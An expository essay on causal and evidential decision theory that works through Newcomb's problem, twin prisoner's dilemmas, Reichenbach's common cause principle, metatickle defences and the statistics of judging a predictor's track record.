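# Do correlations between an agent and a predictor need a common cause? Causal decision theory and logical correlation

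## Predictors, correlated choices and two ways of valuing an act

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when it is unsure how they will turn out. One of its longest-running disputes concerns prediction. Suppose a forecaster who is usually right predicts what an agent will do, and the agent's payoff depends on that prediction. Neither the prediction nor the choice causes the other, because the prediction comes first and the agent never sees it. Yet the two match more often than chance would explain. Philosophers disagree about what must explain this correlation and whether the agent should take it into account when choosing.

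Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one performs it, while causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about. These two theories of rational choice nearly always agree in everyday decisions.

### Newcomb's problem, large and small

The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a player facing a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both.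 The player knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. But nearly everyone who takes one box is in the left column, and nearly everyone who takes both is in the right. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

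A near-infallible predictor is a distraction because it tempts people to suspect magic. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, use a version with a less reliable predictor, adapted from one that Harper published in 1993. The visible box holds $50 and the closed one $1,000 or nothing. The predictor is a personality tester whose questionnaire the player filled in two days ago. The tester put $1,000 in the closed box if the answers pointed to taking only that box, and left it empty if they pointed to taking both. The tester's track record supports 60% confidence that the prediction was right, whichever choice the player makes.

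Suppose that 100 people have played, that half of them took one box, and that the tester was right about 60% of each half.

| | Tester predicted one box | Tester predicted two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Took both boxes | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Two events are *correlated* when the probability that both occur differs from the product of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) starts from the positive case, p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B), which the table illustrates. If the frequencies are a fair guide to the probabilities, the probability that a player takes one box is .5, and so is the probability that the tester predicts one box. The product is .25, but the probability that both occur is .30.

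Predictions can be right most of the time without being correlated with the choices they predict. If 90 players in 100 took both boxes, a tester who ignored the questionnaires and predicted "both" every time would be right 90 times, but the predictions would carry no information about which players took one box. The table shows a correlation because one-box predictions are more common among people who took one box (60%) than among people who took two (40%).

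### The two formulas

Both theories tell an agent to maximize expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable they are. They differ over which probabilities to use. EDT uses the agent's credence (degree of belief) in each state of the world *conditional on the act*:

EU(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is the act, the Sᵢ are the possible states (closed box full, closed box empty), and u(A & Sᵢ) is the value of doing A in that state. With dollars standing in for utility, the small problem comes out as follows:

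- One box: .6 × $1,000 + .4 × $0 = $600
- Both boxes: .4 × $1,050 + .6 × $50 = $450

This amounts to reading the table of 100 players row by row. The fifty who took one box received $600 on average and the fifty who took both received $450, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

CDT replaces the conditional credence with the agent's credence in a subjunctive conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain":

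EU(A) = Σᵢ Cr(A → Sᵢ) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Nothing the player does today can alter what the tester put in the box two days ago. So the credence that the box would be full if the player took one box is simply the credence that it is full, and the same goes for taking both. Call that credence q:

- One box: q × $1,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,050 + (1 − q) × $50 = q × $1,000 + $50

Taking both boxes is $50 better whatever q is, as a column-by-column comparison shows. Among the fifty players whose closed box was full, one-boxers got $1,000 and two-boxers got $1,050. Among the fifty whose closed box was empty, one-boxers got $0 and two-boxers got $50. Across all hundred players, however, two-boxers averaged $150 less than one-boxers, because a larger share of them had an empty closed box.

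Causal decision theorists have other formulas too. David Lewis, for instance, weighted outcomes by credence in complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions agree in cases like Newcomb's.

The *dominance argument* favours taking both boxes, whatever the value of q, on the principle that one should choose an act that does better than the alternative in every possible state. Without a restriction, this principle would let a student conclude that she should not study for an exam because, whether she passes or fails, she would have had more fun not studying. Her argument fails because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole dispute to the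 meaning of "independent". States are *probabilistically* independent of an act if learning of the act would not change one's credence in them. They are *causally* independent if the act has no influence on them. The contents of the tester's box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, so the causal theorist accepts the dominance argument and the evidential theorist rejects it along with the student's.

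One argument for the causal side is hard to dismiss. A friend who has seen inside the closed box and wants the player to end up with as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whether the closed box is full or empty. The player therefore already knows what a better-informed adviser would recommend, but following EDT means taking only the closed box.

One objection to two-boxing is that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers. The usual reply is that two-boxers never had a chance at the large prize, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to take one box. Lewis gives this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, but he calls the result a standoff and admits that the reply will not convert anyone, because a one-boxer can consistently deny that the predictor was rewarding irrationality.

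The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Koberinski and colleagues calculate that in the small problem, EDT favours one-boxing if taking one box raises the player's credence that the box is full by more than .05 compared with taking both. A predictor that is right about 53% of one-boxers and 53% of two-boxers is accurate enough. With the original stakes, Lewis calculates that any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. An evidential decision theorist may therefore give up a sure $1,000 because of a very faint correlation, and should be confident that the correlation exists.

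### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Boxes and predictors are not essential. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a woman and her clone whom the police have arrested and hold separately. Each can confess or stay silent, and neither cares what happens to the other. Their sentences are:

| | Copy confesses | Copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years (copy gets 10) |
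| Stay silent | 10 years (copy gets 0) | 1 year |

Confessing dominates silence because it saves the prisoner five years if her copy confesses and one year if the copy stays silent. Her choice doesn't affect the copy's, so CDT recommends confessing, and two prisoners who follow it serve five years each. If she is certain that her copy will choose as she does, EDT compares one year for silence with five for confession and recommends silence. EDT also recommends silence if she is 80% confident that they will choose alike, since the expected sentence is then 2.8 years for silence and 4 for confession. It recommends confessing only if her confidence is below five in seven, or about 71%.

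In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. His argument removes the inessential features of Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided that the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the payoff depends on some process from which one *could* predict the choice. The best such process is to build a replica of the player, put it in a replica of the situation, and see what it does. The most readily available replica of a person, though often a poor one, is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

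Lewis held that a prisoner should confess however alike the two prisoners are, and however sure they are of deciding alike. Other philosophers find this perverse, and functional decision theory, a newer rival to causal decision theory, was developed partly to avoid this result. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if setting the output of their decision function everywhere that function runs.

### Two claims that need separating

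Someone who thinks the prisoner should ignore her copy might be making either of two claims. The first, about which correlations exist, is that *a correlation without a common cause is not real*. If neither event causes the other and nothing earlier influences both, any apparent match is an accident, and there is no reason to expect it to continue. This claim draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, according to which correlated events that do not cause each other share an earlier cause. The second claim, about rational choice, is that *a real correlation without causal influence is no reason to act*. On this view, however reliable the match is, it is only evidence about something the agent cannot change, and to act for its sake is to follow what Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

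Neither claim implies the other, though they are easy to confuse because both lead to the advice to disregard the copy. Lewis held the claim about choice while granting that the prisoners' choices could be correlated to any degree. An evidential decision theorist could agree that every real correlation has a causal explanation and still act on those correlations.

A correlation can have a common cause and still make no difference to what CDT recommends. Tobacco companies once suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a toy model of a person who believes this. She values smoking at 1 unit and cancer at −10, and her credence that she will get cancer is .8 if she smokes and .2 if she does not. The evidential expected utility of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so EDT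 apparently recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because it leaves her one unit better off whether or not she has the gene.

Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker already feels the desire to smoke, so lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence about the gene. If that is right, the correlation exists in the population but not given what she knows, and EDT also permits her to smoke. The reply does not affect the claim about choice, but it does show that an evidential theorist has to ask whether a correlation still holds given everything the agent knows when she chooses.

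Not all defenders of CDT state the claim about choice as strictly as Lewis does. Koberinski and colleagues defend the theory and take both boxes in the small problem. But they accept that quantum physics may contain lawlike, non-causal correlations, and they think a causal decision theorist should use them. For them, "cause" was always a stand-in for physical dependence in nature. On that reading, showing that a correlation is non-causal is not enough to show that CDT must ignore it.

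### Where a match might come from

In the personality tester case, the obvious candidate for explaining the correlation is a common physical cause. The player's character shaped the questionnaire answers two days ago and shapes the choice today.

The twin prisoners' choices may match because both prisoners run the same computation. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, compares them to two calculators that both display 4 when given "2 + 2", with no signal between them. On this view, the prediction and the choice agree because both result from applying the same decision procedure to the same input. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes the link between player and predictor in the same way. What a replica is made of hardly matters, and Lewis allowed it to consist of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. But a clone also shares a physical origin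 with the person she came from, so we cannot tell from the prisoners' case alone whether the computation contributes anything that the common origin does not.

The remaining candidate is a bare regularity, a correlation with no underlying connection. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries. They tend to be high in the same years, but nobody has any reason to think they share a cause.

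## Why a correlation is thought to need a common cause

An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the common cause principle, by Frank Arntzenius, describes two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always at the same time. Unlike the match between sea levels and bread prices, this one seems to need an explanation, and the natural guess is that the geysers share a source. Hans Reichenbach formulated this kind of reasoning as a principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956.

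The principle applies when two events A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other. In that case, Reichenbach held, some earlier event C causes both of them and meets four conditions:

- P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), so A and B are independent given that C happened.
- P(A & B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C), so they are also independent given that C did not happen.
- P(A | C) > P(A | not-C), so C makes A more likely.
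- P(B | C) > P(B | not-C), so C makes B more likely.

Reichenbach called the relation in the two equations *screening off*. A fact screens off A from B when, once the fact is known, learning A gives no further information about B. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the weather from the barometer.

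Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability .8 if it is tainted and .1 if it is not. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Even when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only about .88, since they can fall ill on the same night for separate reasons. So the principle lets us infer from a pattern of joint illness that a common cause is sometimes at work, but not whether it was at work on a particular night.

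### A trait behind the choice and the prediction

Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. Suppose that half of all people have some trait, that people with the trait take one box 90% of the time, and that people without it do so 10% of the time. The predictor cannot see the choice but can detect signs of the trait. It predicts one-boxing for 90% of the people who have the trait and 10% of the people who don't, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the players' lapses from their usual behaviour. Two hundred players would on average divide like this:

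| | Took one box, predicted one | Took one box, predicted both | Took both, predicted one | Took both, predicted both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the trait | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 without it | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Half the players take one box, and the predictor predicts one-boxing for half of them. If choice and prediction were independent, the probability that a player takes one box and is predicted to do so would be .25. The actual probability is 82 in 200, or .41.

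Within either group the correlation disappears. Of the 90 players with the trait who took one box, the predictor expected 81 to take one box, or 90%. Of the 10 with the trait who took both, it expected 9 to take one box, also 90%. Once we know that a player has the trait, learning her choice gives us no more information about the prediction.

A short formula shows where the extra .16 comes from. Whenever both C and its absence screen off A from B,

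P(A & B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)]

Here the right-hand side is .5 × .5 × .8 × .8 = .16. Reichenbach's inequalities make both square brackets positive, so his four conditions together guarantee a correlation. The correlation also depends on whether the trait varies from person to person. If everyone had it, P(not-C) would be zero and the choices would no longer be correlated with the predictions, even though the trait would still influence both just as strongly.

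The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a common cause need not meet the four conditions, and that meeting them does not make something a common cause. If A causes C and C causes B, for instance, C can screen off A from B just as a common cause would, so probabilities alone do not determine the direction of causation.

### Where screening off comes from

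A single event is often not enough to screen off a correlation. Arntzenius describes two strangers, Harry and Johnny, who normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Each sometimes waits for the next train if the first is full or has no dining car. Their choices of train are therefore correlated. Knowing whether the first train was full removes only part of the correlation, because the dining car also influences both men. Removing the rest requires knowing whether the train had a dining car as well.

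The modern version of the principle allows for any number of causes. Researchers draw a causal model as a graph without loops, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The *causal Markov condition* is the rule that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. In the trait example, the trait is the only direct cause of the choice in the graph, and the choice does not affect the prediction, so the condition implies that the trait screens off the choice from the prediction.

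One reason to accept this condition is a theorem that Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma published in 1991. It starts from a deterministic picture in which the direct causes of a variable X, together with a background term U, fix its value completely:

X = f(direct causes of X, U)

Each variable has its own background term, which stands for every influence on that variable that the graph leaves out. The theorem assumes that these terms are all probabilistically independent of one another.

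1. Because the graph has no loops, we can trace every variable back to background terms: its own and those of the variables upstream of it. The background term of X therefore plays no part in fixing any variable that X does not affect.
2. Since the background terms are independent, learning the values of variables that X does not affect tells us nothing about X's own background term.
3. Once we know the direct causes of X, its background term is the only thing about X still in doubt. So those other variables tell us nothing more about X, which is the causal Markov condition.

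Reichenbach's principle follows. Suppose that A and B are correlated and neither causes the other. Some route in the graph must connect them, and a route on which two arrows meet head to head carries no correlation unless we have information about the variable where they meet or something downstream of it. Since neither A nor B causes the other, a route without such a meeting point can't follow the arrows all the way from one to the other. It must go against the arrows from A to some variable and then along the arrows to B, which makes that variable a common cause of both.

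This argument depends mostly on the independence of the background terms. Suppose a ten-sided die represents every influence on the choice other than the trait. A player with the trait takes one box unless the die shows a ten, and a player without it takes one box only if the die shows a ten. A second die determines the prediction by the same rule. Two separate dice give the table above. If a single die is used for both, the prediction always matches the choice. Among players with the trait, the probability of one-boxing together with a one-box prediction then rises from .81 to .90, and we can learn a great deal about the prediction from a player's choice even if we already know that she has the trait. The arrows from trait to choice and from trait to prediction are unchanged, but the trait no longer screens off the choice from the prediction.

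A defender of the principle would add the shared die to the graph as a second common cause. This repair works here because the trait and the die together screen off the choice from the prediction. But it works in general only if correlated background terms always have a common cause, which is the principle itself applied to those terms. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the causal Markov condition cannot be used to justify Reichenbach's principle.

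Arntzenius looks for a justification in physics instead. Whether bad food makes one of the actors ill depends on countless small facts about that actor's body. Those facts have developed chaotically and separately from the corresponding facts about the other actor, so there is good reason to expect the two sets of facts to be independent. He thinks the same holds for most processes that separate and then stay apart in space. Papineau (1988) likewise tried to explain why common causes screen off their effects from one another, by appealing to the background conditions that help to produce those effects.

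But microscopic chaos does not make every pair of quantities independent. Arntzenius imagines two independent quantities, each equal to 1 or −1 with even odds. Their sum and difference are correlated, because whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference must be 0. This correlation has no common cause of the ordinary kind, and the principle would fail constantly for anyone who described the world in terms of sums and differences. Arntzenius considers the principle a good approximation for separate things described in natural terms, but not a fundamental law.

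In the case of the personality tester, it is reasonable to claim that a correlation without a common cause is not real. The tester and the player have been apart for two days, so we can expect the small accidents that influence one to be independent of those that influence the other. This independence is less obvious for two machines that run the same computation.

### Matches that selection creates

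Selecting which records to keep is also a familiar way to produce a correlation between events that share no cause. Suppose a predictor knows nothing about the players and flips a fair coin to make each prediction. If 50 of 100 players take one box, each combination of choice and prediction will occur 25 times on average. Now suppose the predictor's publicist throws away the record of every game in which the prediction was wrong. Fifty games remain, and the prediction matches the choice in all of them. In these records, the probability of one-boxing together with a one-box prediction is .5, twice the .25 that independence would give.

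Whether the publicist keeps a record depends on both the choice and the prediction, so being on file is a common *effect* of the two, with an arrow from each pointing to it in the graph. Two independent causes usually become correlated when we look only at cases where their common effect occurred, because once we know one cause, the other has to be whatever would have produced that effect. The causal Markov condition allows this correlation, which is also consistent with Reichenbach's principle as long as the principle concerns the probabilities for all players and not only for those on file.

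A player who reads these records before choosing should ignore them. Whichever way she chooses, the coin is as likely to have landed on one box as on both. Her choice would be evidence about the prediction only if she knew in advance that the publicist would keep her game in the records. A predictor with no ability can therefore have an apparently excellent track record, so an evidential decision theorist needs to know how the cases in it were selected.

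### How CDT treats the common cause

Suppose the record is genuine and the correlation comes from the trait. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and causal graphs show why. They let us distinguish *observing* that a variable has some value from *setting* it to that value. Seeing the mercury in a barometer fall is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the mercury down by hand will not cause a storm.

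Pearl represents setting a variable, which he calls an *intervention*, by deleting the arrows that lead into it. Everything else in the graph stays as it was. In the trait example, the probability of any combination of trait (C), choice (A) and prediction (B) is the product

P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | C)

If we merely observe that a player took one box, we keep all three factors and update on what we saw. One-boxers usually have the trait, so the probability that she has it rises from .5 to .9, and the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing rises to .82. If we intervene to make her take one box, we delete the middle factor, because the trait no longer has a say in what she does. The link from trait to prediction remains:

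P(B | do(A)) = P(C) × P(B | C) + P(not-C) × P(B | not-C) = .5 × .9 + .5 × .1 = .5

The notation do(A) marks an act that we set rather than observe. The probability of a one-box prediction is the same .5 if we make her take both. With the original stakes, the two ways of supposing an act lead to very different sums:

| | Observing the act (EDT) | Setting the act (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $820,000 | $500,000 |
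| Both boxes | $181,000 | $501,000 |

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reaches the same conclusion using subjunctive conditionals. To work out what would happen if an agent did something, we imagine a world that is like ours until just before the act, departs from it only enough to let the act happen, and then follows the same laws. In that world, the player's trait and the contents of the box are the same as in ours.

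A causal decision theorist cuts the arrow from trait to act in order to evaluate her options. She can still believe that the trait influenced her and that her choice has causes. She can also use any evidence about her trait that she has before she chooses. If she remembers taking one box in many earlier games, she should be fairly confident that she has the trait and that the closed box is full. But she should be equally confident whether she is considering taking one box or both, so she should still expect $1,000 more from taking both.

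### Eells's argument that EDT takes both boxes too

In *Rational Decision and Causality*, the philosopher Ellery Eells agrees with causal decision theorists that the right choice is to take both boxes, but denies that this is a reason to give up EDT. He argues that EDT, properly applied, also recommends both boxes, even though it has no operation for cutting arrows.

Eells's argument extends the "tickle" defence, the reply about the smoker who already feels the desire to smoke. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a player who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her actions give her no further evidence about the box. Real players have no such tickle, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always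 serves the same purpose. The literature calls this knowledge a "metatickle".

Eells's crucial assumption is that a trait can influence a rational person's choice only by giving that person beliefs and desires that make one act look best. She then performs the act because it looks best. He also assumes that she knows this. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the reasoning in symbols. Let R be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and let A, B and C be the act, the prediction and the trait, as before.

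1. The trait influences the act only through R. So once R is given, the trait makes no further difference to how likely the act is: P(A | R & C) = P(A | R & not-C).
2. Independence runs both ways. So once R is given, the act tells us nothing about the trait: P(C | A & R) = P(C | not-A & R).
3. The act was evidence about the prediction only because it was evidence about the trait. So once R is given, the act tells us nothing about the prediction either: P(B | A & R) = P(B | not-A & R).

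An agent who knows R therefore has the same credence that the box is full whichever act she considers, even if she hasn't worked out whether she has the trait. Suppose her reasons leave her 70% confident that she does. Her credence that the predictor expected one-boxing is then .7 × .9 + .3 × .1 = .66 for either act, so one-boxing is worth $660,000 to her and two-boxing $661,000. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, although its formula contains no causal term.

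If this is right, everyday examples are much less interesting. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich (1985) argues that EDT and CDT give the same results in normal circumstances, so we cannot use our intuitions about familiar decisions to settle which theory is correct. He rejects CDT on other grounds, including that it is more complicated and that it sometimes makes every available act irrational.

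Step 3 also assumes that the trait screens off the act from the prediction, as Reichenbach's conditions require. The shared die example showed how a common cause can fail to do this. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) set out to defend EDT without this assumption. They say that the theory's presuppositions concern the nature of rational deliberation, not the nature of causality.

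Armendt (1988) describes how the defence works in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, though he thinks it fails. The defence assumes that a rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, whatever caused that choice. But the payoffs depend on what she does, and people do not always carry out their choices. Eells and Sober therefore also need to assume that the agent believes that if she slips, the direction of the slip is random with respect to the outcome she cares about.

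### Slips that two agents share

It is realistic to assume that an agent's reasons do not entirely fix her act, and the defence needs this assumption. If she were certain that her reasons would make her take both boxes, she would give one-boxing a probability of zero. The ordinary definition of conditional probability would then leave her expectations given one-boxing undefined, so EDT could not compare the two acts. Because the defence needs other influences on her act, it matters what they are correlated with.

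Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoners uses this. Each prisoner believes that she might decide to confess but end up silent, or the reverse, and that whatever would make her slip would probably make her twin slip too. Suppose the prison sentences are the same as in the earlier example, and a prisoner knows that both of them have decided to confess, that each has a one in ten chance of slipping, and that they always slip together. If she confesses, her twin does too, and she serves five years. If she stays silent, her twin has also slipped, and she serves one. EDT therefore ranks silence above confession, even though she knows her beliefs, her desires and the outcome of her deliberation perfectly. Armendt points out that no amount of knowledge of her reasons will help, because the slip doesn't come from them. The case has the same structure as the shared die, with the slips as correlated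 background terms.

Eells and Sober reply that such an agent is hardly facing a decision. If she thinks that her act will be made to fit the correlation however she deliberates, she should not think that standards of rational choice apply to her. If the interference is weaker, they say, EDT goes wrong only to the extent that those standards don't apply. Armendt accepts the point about an agent who has just one act open to her. But correlated slips can be much rarer, and her deliberation then still largely determines what she does. Even if decision theory applies to her only to some degree, he argues, it does apply, and EDT gives her bad advice.

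Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants that the twins case is possible but finds it far-fetched. A stroke might silence a prisoner who has decided to confess, and one who has decided to stay silent might talk because someone drugged her, but Sobel asks why she would expect these things to happen to her if and only if they happen to her twin. This objection seems right for two people in separate cells, but it is less convincing for exact replicas, whose lapses could come from the same fault in the same mechanism.

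The twins were also a problem for Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern EDT, who had proposed a revision of his theory. He suggested that an agent should choose a *ratifiable* act, meaning one that would still look at least as good as the alternatives on the assumption that she had finally decided on it. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the ratifiable act is to confess. Once a prisoner assumes that her decision is made, performing the act gives her no further evidence about her twin, and confessing shortens her sentence whatever the twin does. But if the twins' slips between deciding and acting are correlated, the act is still evidence after the decision, and only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was the right choice, and Sobel reports that he had given up the proposal by 1983.

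### Reasons an agent does not know

Leaving slips aside, people often don't know why they want something or how much they want it. The argument then covers only part of the correlation. With the original stakes, EDT still favours one box if the rest of the correlation makes the agent's credence in the million more than .001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In the trait example, this difference is .82 − .18 = .64 for someone who knows nothing about her reasons, so self-knowledge has to reduce it to about 1/640 of its size before EDT switches to both boxes.

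So at best the defence shows that EDT gives causal advice to agents with exceptional insight into themselves. Sobel quotes Eells's remark that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents". CDT avoids this difficulty because it gives the same advice whether or not the agent knows her motives. An evidential decision theorist could answer that the less insightful agent does learn something about the box from her act, and so should take only one box. This is consistent, but it gives up Eells's aim of showing that the evidential rule always recommends taking two boxes.

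### When the predictor anticipates the last step

A predictor might also consider how an agent reasons from her beliefs and desires. Two players can want money equally, believe the same things about the boxes, and still choose differently because one follows EDT and the other CDT. A player who knew her own beliefs about the boxes and her desire for money would then still not know everything the predictor relied on. Eells rules this out by assuming, as Khan explains, that the agent believes the common cause has no significant effect on her decision rule, because whatever made her rational, such as her training, will overwhelm it. That assumption is plausible for a smoking gene, but much less so for a predictor who has studied how people approach Newcomb's problem.

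Even if the player knows which rule she follows, she does not know what it will recommend until she has finished applying it, but a predictor that has already completed the same deliberation does. So when she reaches her conclusion, she also learns something about the prediction.

Jeffrey and Eells both answered this by letting the agent take her own deliberation into account as it proceeds. She calculates, notices which way she is leaning, treats that as evidence about the box, and calculates again. Jeffrey held that the beliefs and desires that count are the ones she has at the end of this process, when the act would provide no further information. Huttegger thinks neither adequately explained how she gets there, and he credits Brian Skyrms with identifying a more basic problem. In Skyrms's model, an agent who leans towards taking one box becomes more confident that the million is there,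 which makes taking both look better. The process can stop when the two acts look equally good, leaving her undecided and the correlation not fully screened off.

Huttegger changes one of the assumptions that Skyrms, Eells and Jeffrey shared, and finds plausible models in which the deliberating evidentialist ends up taking both boxes. But he says that causal and evidential decision theory still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, and van Fraassen's twins are in that position.

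Khan shows that the reconciliation is also less secure outside Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, a woman learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost. Simple EDT recommends staying, since Death will probably find her either way and staying avoids the cost. Simple CDT gives no stable recommendation, because as soon as she favours one city the other looks safer. On more sophisticated versions of CDT, she flees with a probability slightly below one half. Khan proves that in Newcomb's problem Huttegger's deliberation ends in the same choice however the metatickle operates along the way. In Death in Damascus the outcome depends on how it operates, and the evidentialist matches the sophisticated causalist only under further assumptions that Khan finds questionable.

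According to Sobel, deliberation can even remove the correlation completely and leave EDT with the wrong answer. He imagines that he is in a cinema and wants popcorn, but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too quickly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if this signal prompts him to. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. When he notices that he is now likely to go, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, and EDT then recommends going even more strongly. In the end he is nearly certain that there is popcorn whether he goes or not. His act no longer provides any evidence, but he still decides to go, and there is no popcorn. CDT, applied to his original belief, would have recommended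 staying in his seat.

This possibility is hard to see in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is better whether the closed box is full or empty, so any deliberation that removes the correlation will end in taking both. Going for popcorn, however, is better only if there is some. Eells denied that the case is a genuine counterexample, and the agent's reasoning does look suspicious. He knows that a calculation, not a hidden signal on a screen, is drawing him to the lobby, so it is unclear why he should keep treating his inclination as a sign of such a signal. An agent who paid attention to the source of his inclination would not have raised his confidence in the first place.

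That reply works because the vendor's stock has no connection with the calculation. A player whose predictor has run the same calculation as her cannot reply this way. When she notices that her reasoning favours taking one box, she cannot dismiss this as irrelevant to the prediction, because the predictor has reproduced that reasoning.

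## How a track record separates a real correlation from chance

So far we have taken the correlation between choice and prediction as given. A real player would have only a list of past games from which to judge whether the predictor has any ability.

*Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation*, an online essay from 2026, proposes the rule that a correlation is either a coincidence or the result of a causal link. The link may be a common cause, as when warm weather increases both ice cream sales and violent crime. This rule is close to Reichenbach's principle but adds a statistical test to rule out coincidence.

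The test uses the *p-value*, which is the probability of a match at least as good as the one observed if there is no link. Two fair coins agree on half of all flips, so they agree on ten flips in a row once in 1,024 trials on average. A predictor who flips a coin to call each game has the same chance of getting ten games right in a row. The essay originally set our confidence in a causal link at one minus the p-value, which would be 99.9% for this record.

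Now suppose that 1,000 people each predict ten games by flipping coins. On average, about one of them will get all ten right, and there is a 62% chance that at least one will. If we see only that person's record, the p-value is still 1 in 1,024, but we should expect about five correct predictions in the next ten games. The perfect record is *sampling noise*, an apparent correlation that arises by chance in a finite sample and does not persist in further data.

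The same thing happens when researchers compare many variables. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, another online essay, points out that 40 variables give 780 pairs to compare. If none of them were related, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still flag about 39 pairs. One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more candidates. Someone who would accept a 5% risk of a false alarm for one predictor can divide that risk by 1,000 for a thousand predictors, which means requiring fifteen straight hits instead of five. A simpler remedy is to pick the predictor with the perfect record and watch ten new games.

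### From a record to odds

A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that a p-value is not the probability of coincidence, and its author conceded that the original wording had ignored how plausible a link was to begin with. Bayes' theorem takes this into account:

odds of a link after the record = odds before × P(record | link) / P(record | luck)

Suppose a predictor with a real link to the players is never wrong. It will get twenty games out of twenty right, while a coin-flipper has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of doing so. Twenty correct predictions therefore multiply the odds of a link by about a million. If we initially thought the chance of a link was one in a million, we should now think it is about even, because if one predictor in a million is genuine and the rest are coin-flippers, about two in a million will have perfect records after twenty games, the genuine one and a lucky coin-flipper.

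The essay, written by a plant biologist, uses an example to show why the starting odds matter. The biologist considers a p-value below .05 good enough evidence that disabling a promising gene raises the level of an amino acid in a plant, but would want a p-value below .001 in at least two independent experiments before telling anyone that disabling it makes the plant telepathic.

Less reliable predictors need longer track records to be distinguished from chance. Twenty straight hits multiply the odds of a 90% predictor against a coin-flipper by about 127,000. The personality tester's record of 60 hits in 100 games multiplies the odds of a 60% predictor by only about 7.5. At that hit rate, it takes almost 690 games to give as much evidence as twenty straight hits give for a perfect predictor.

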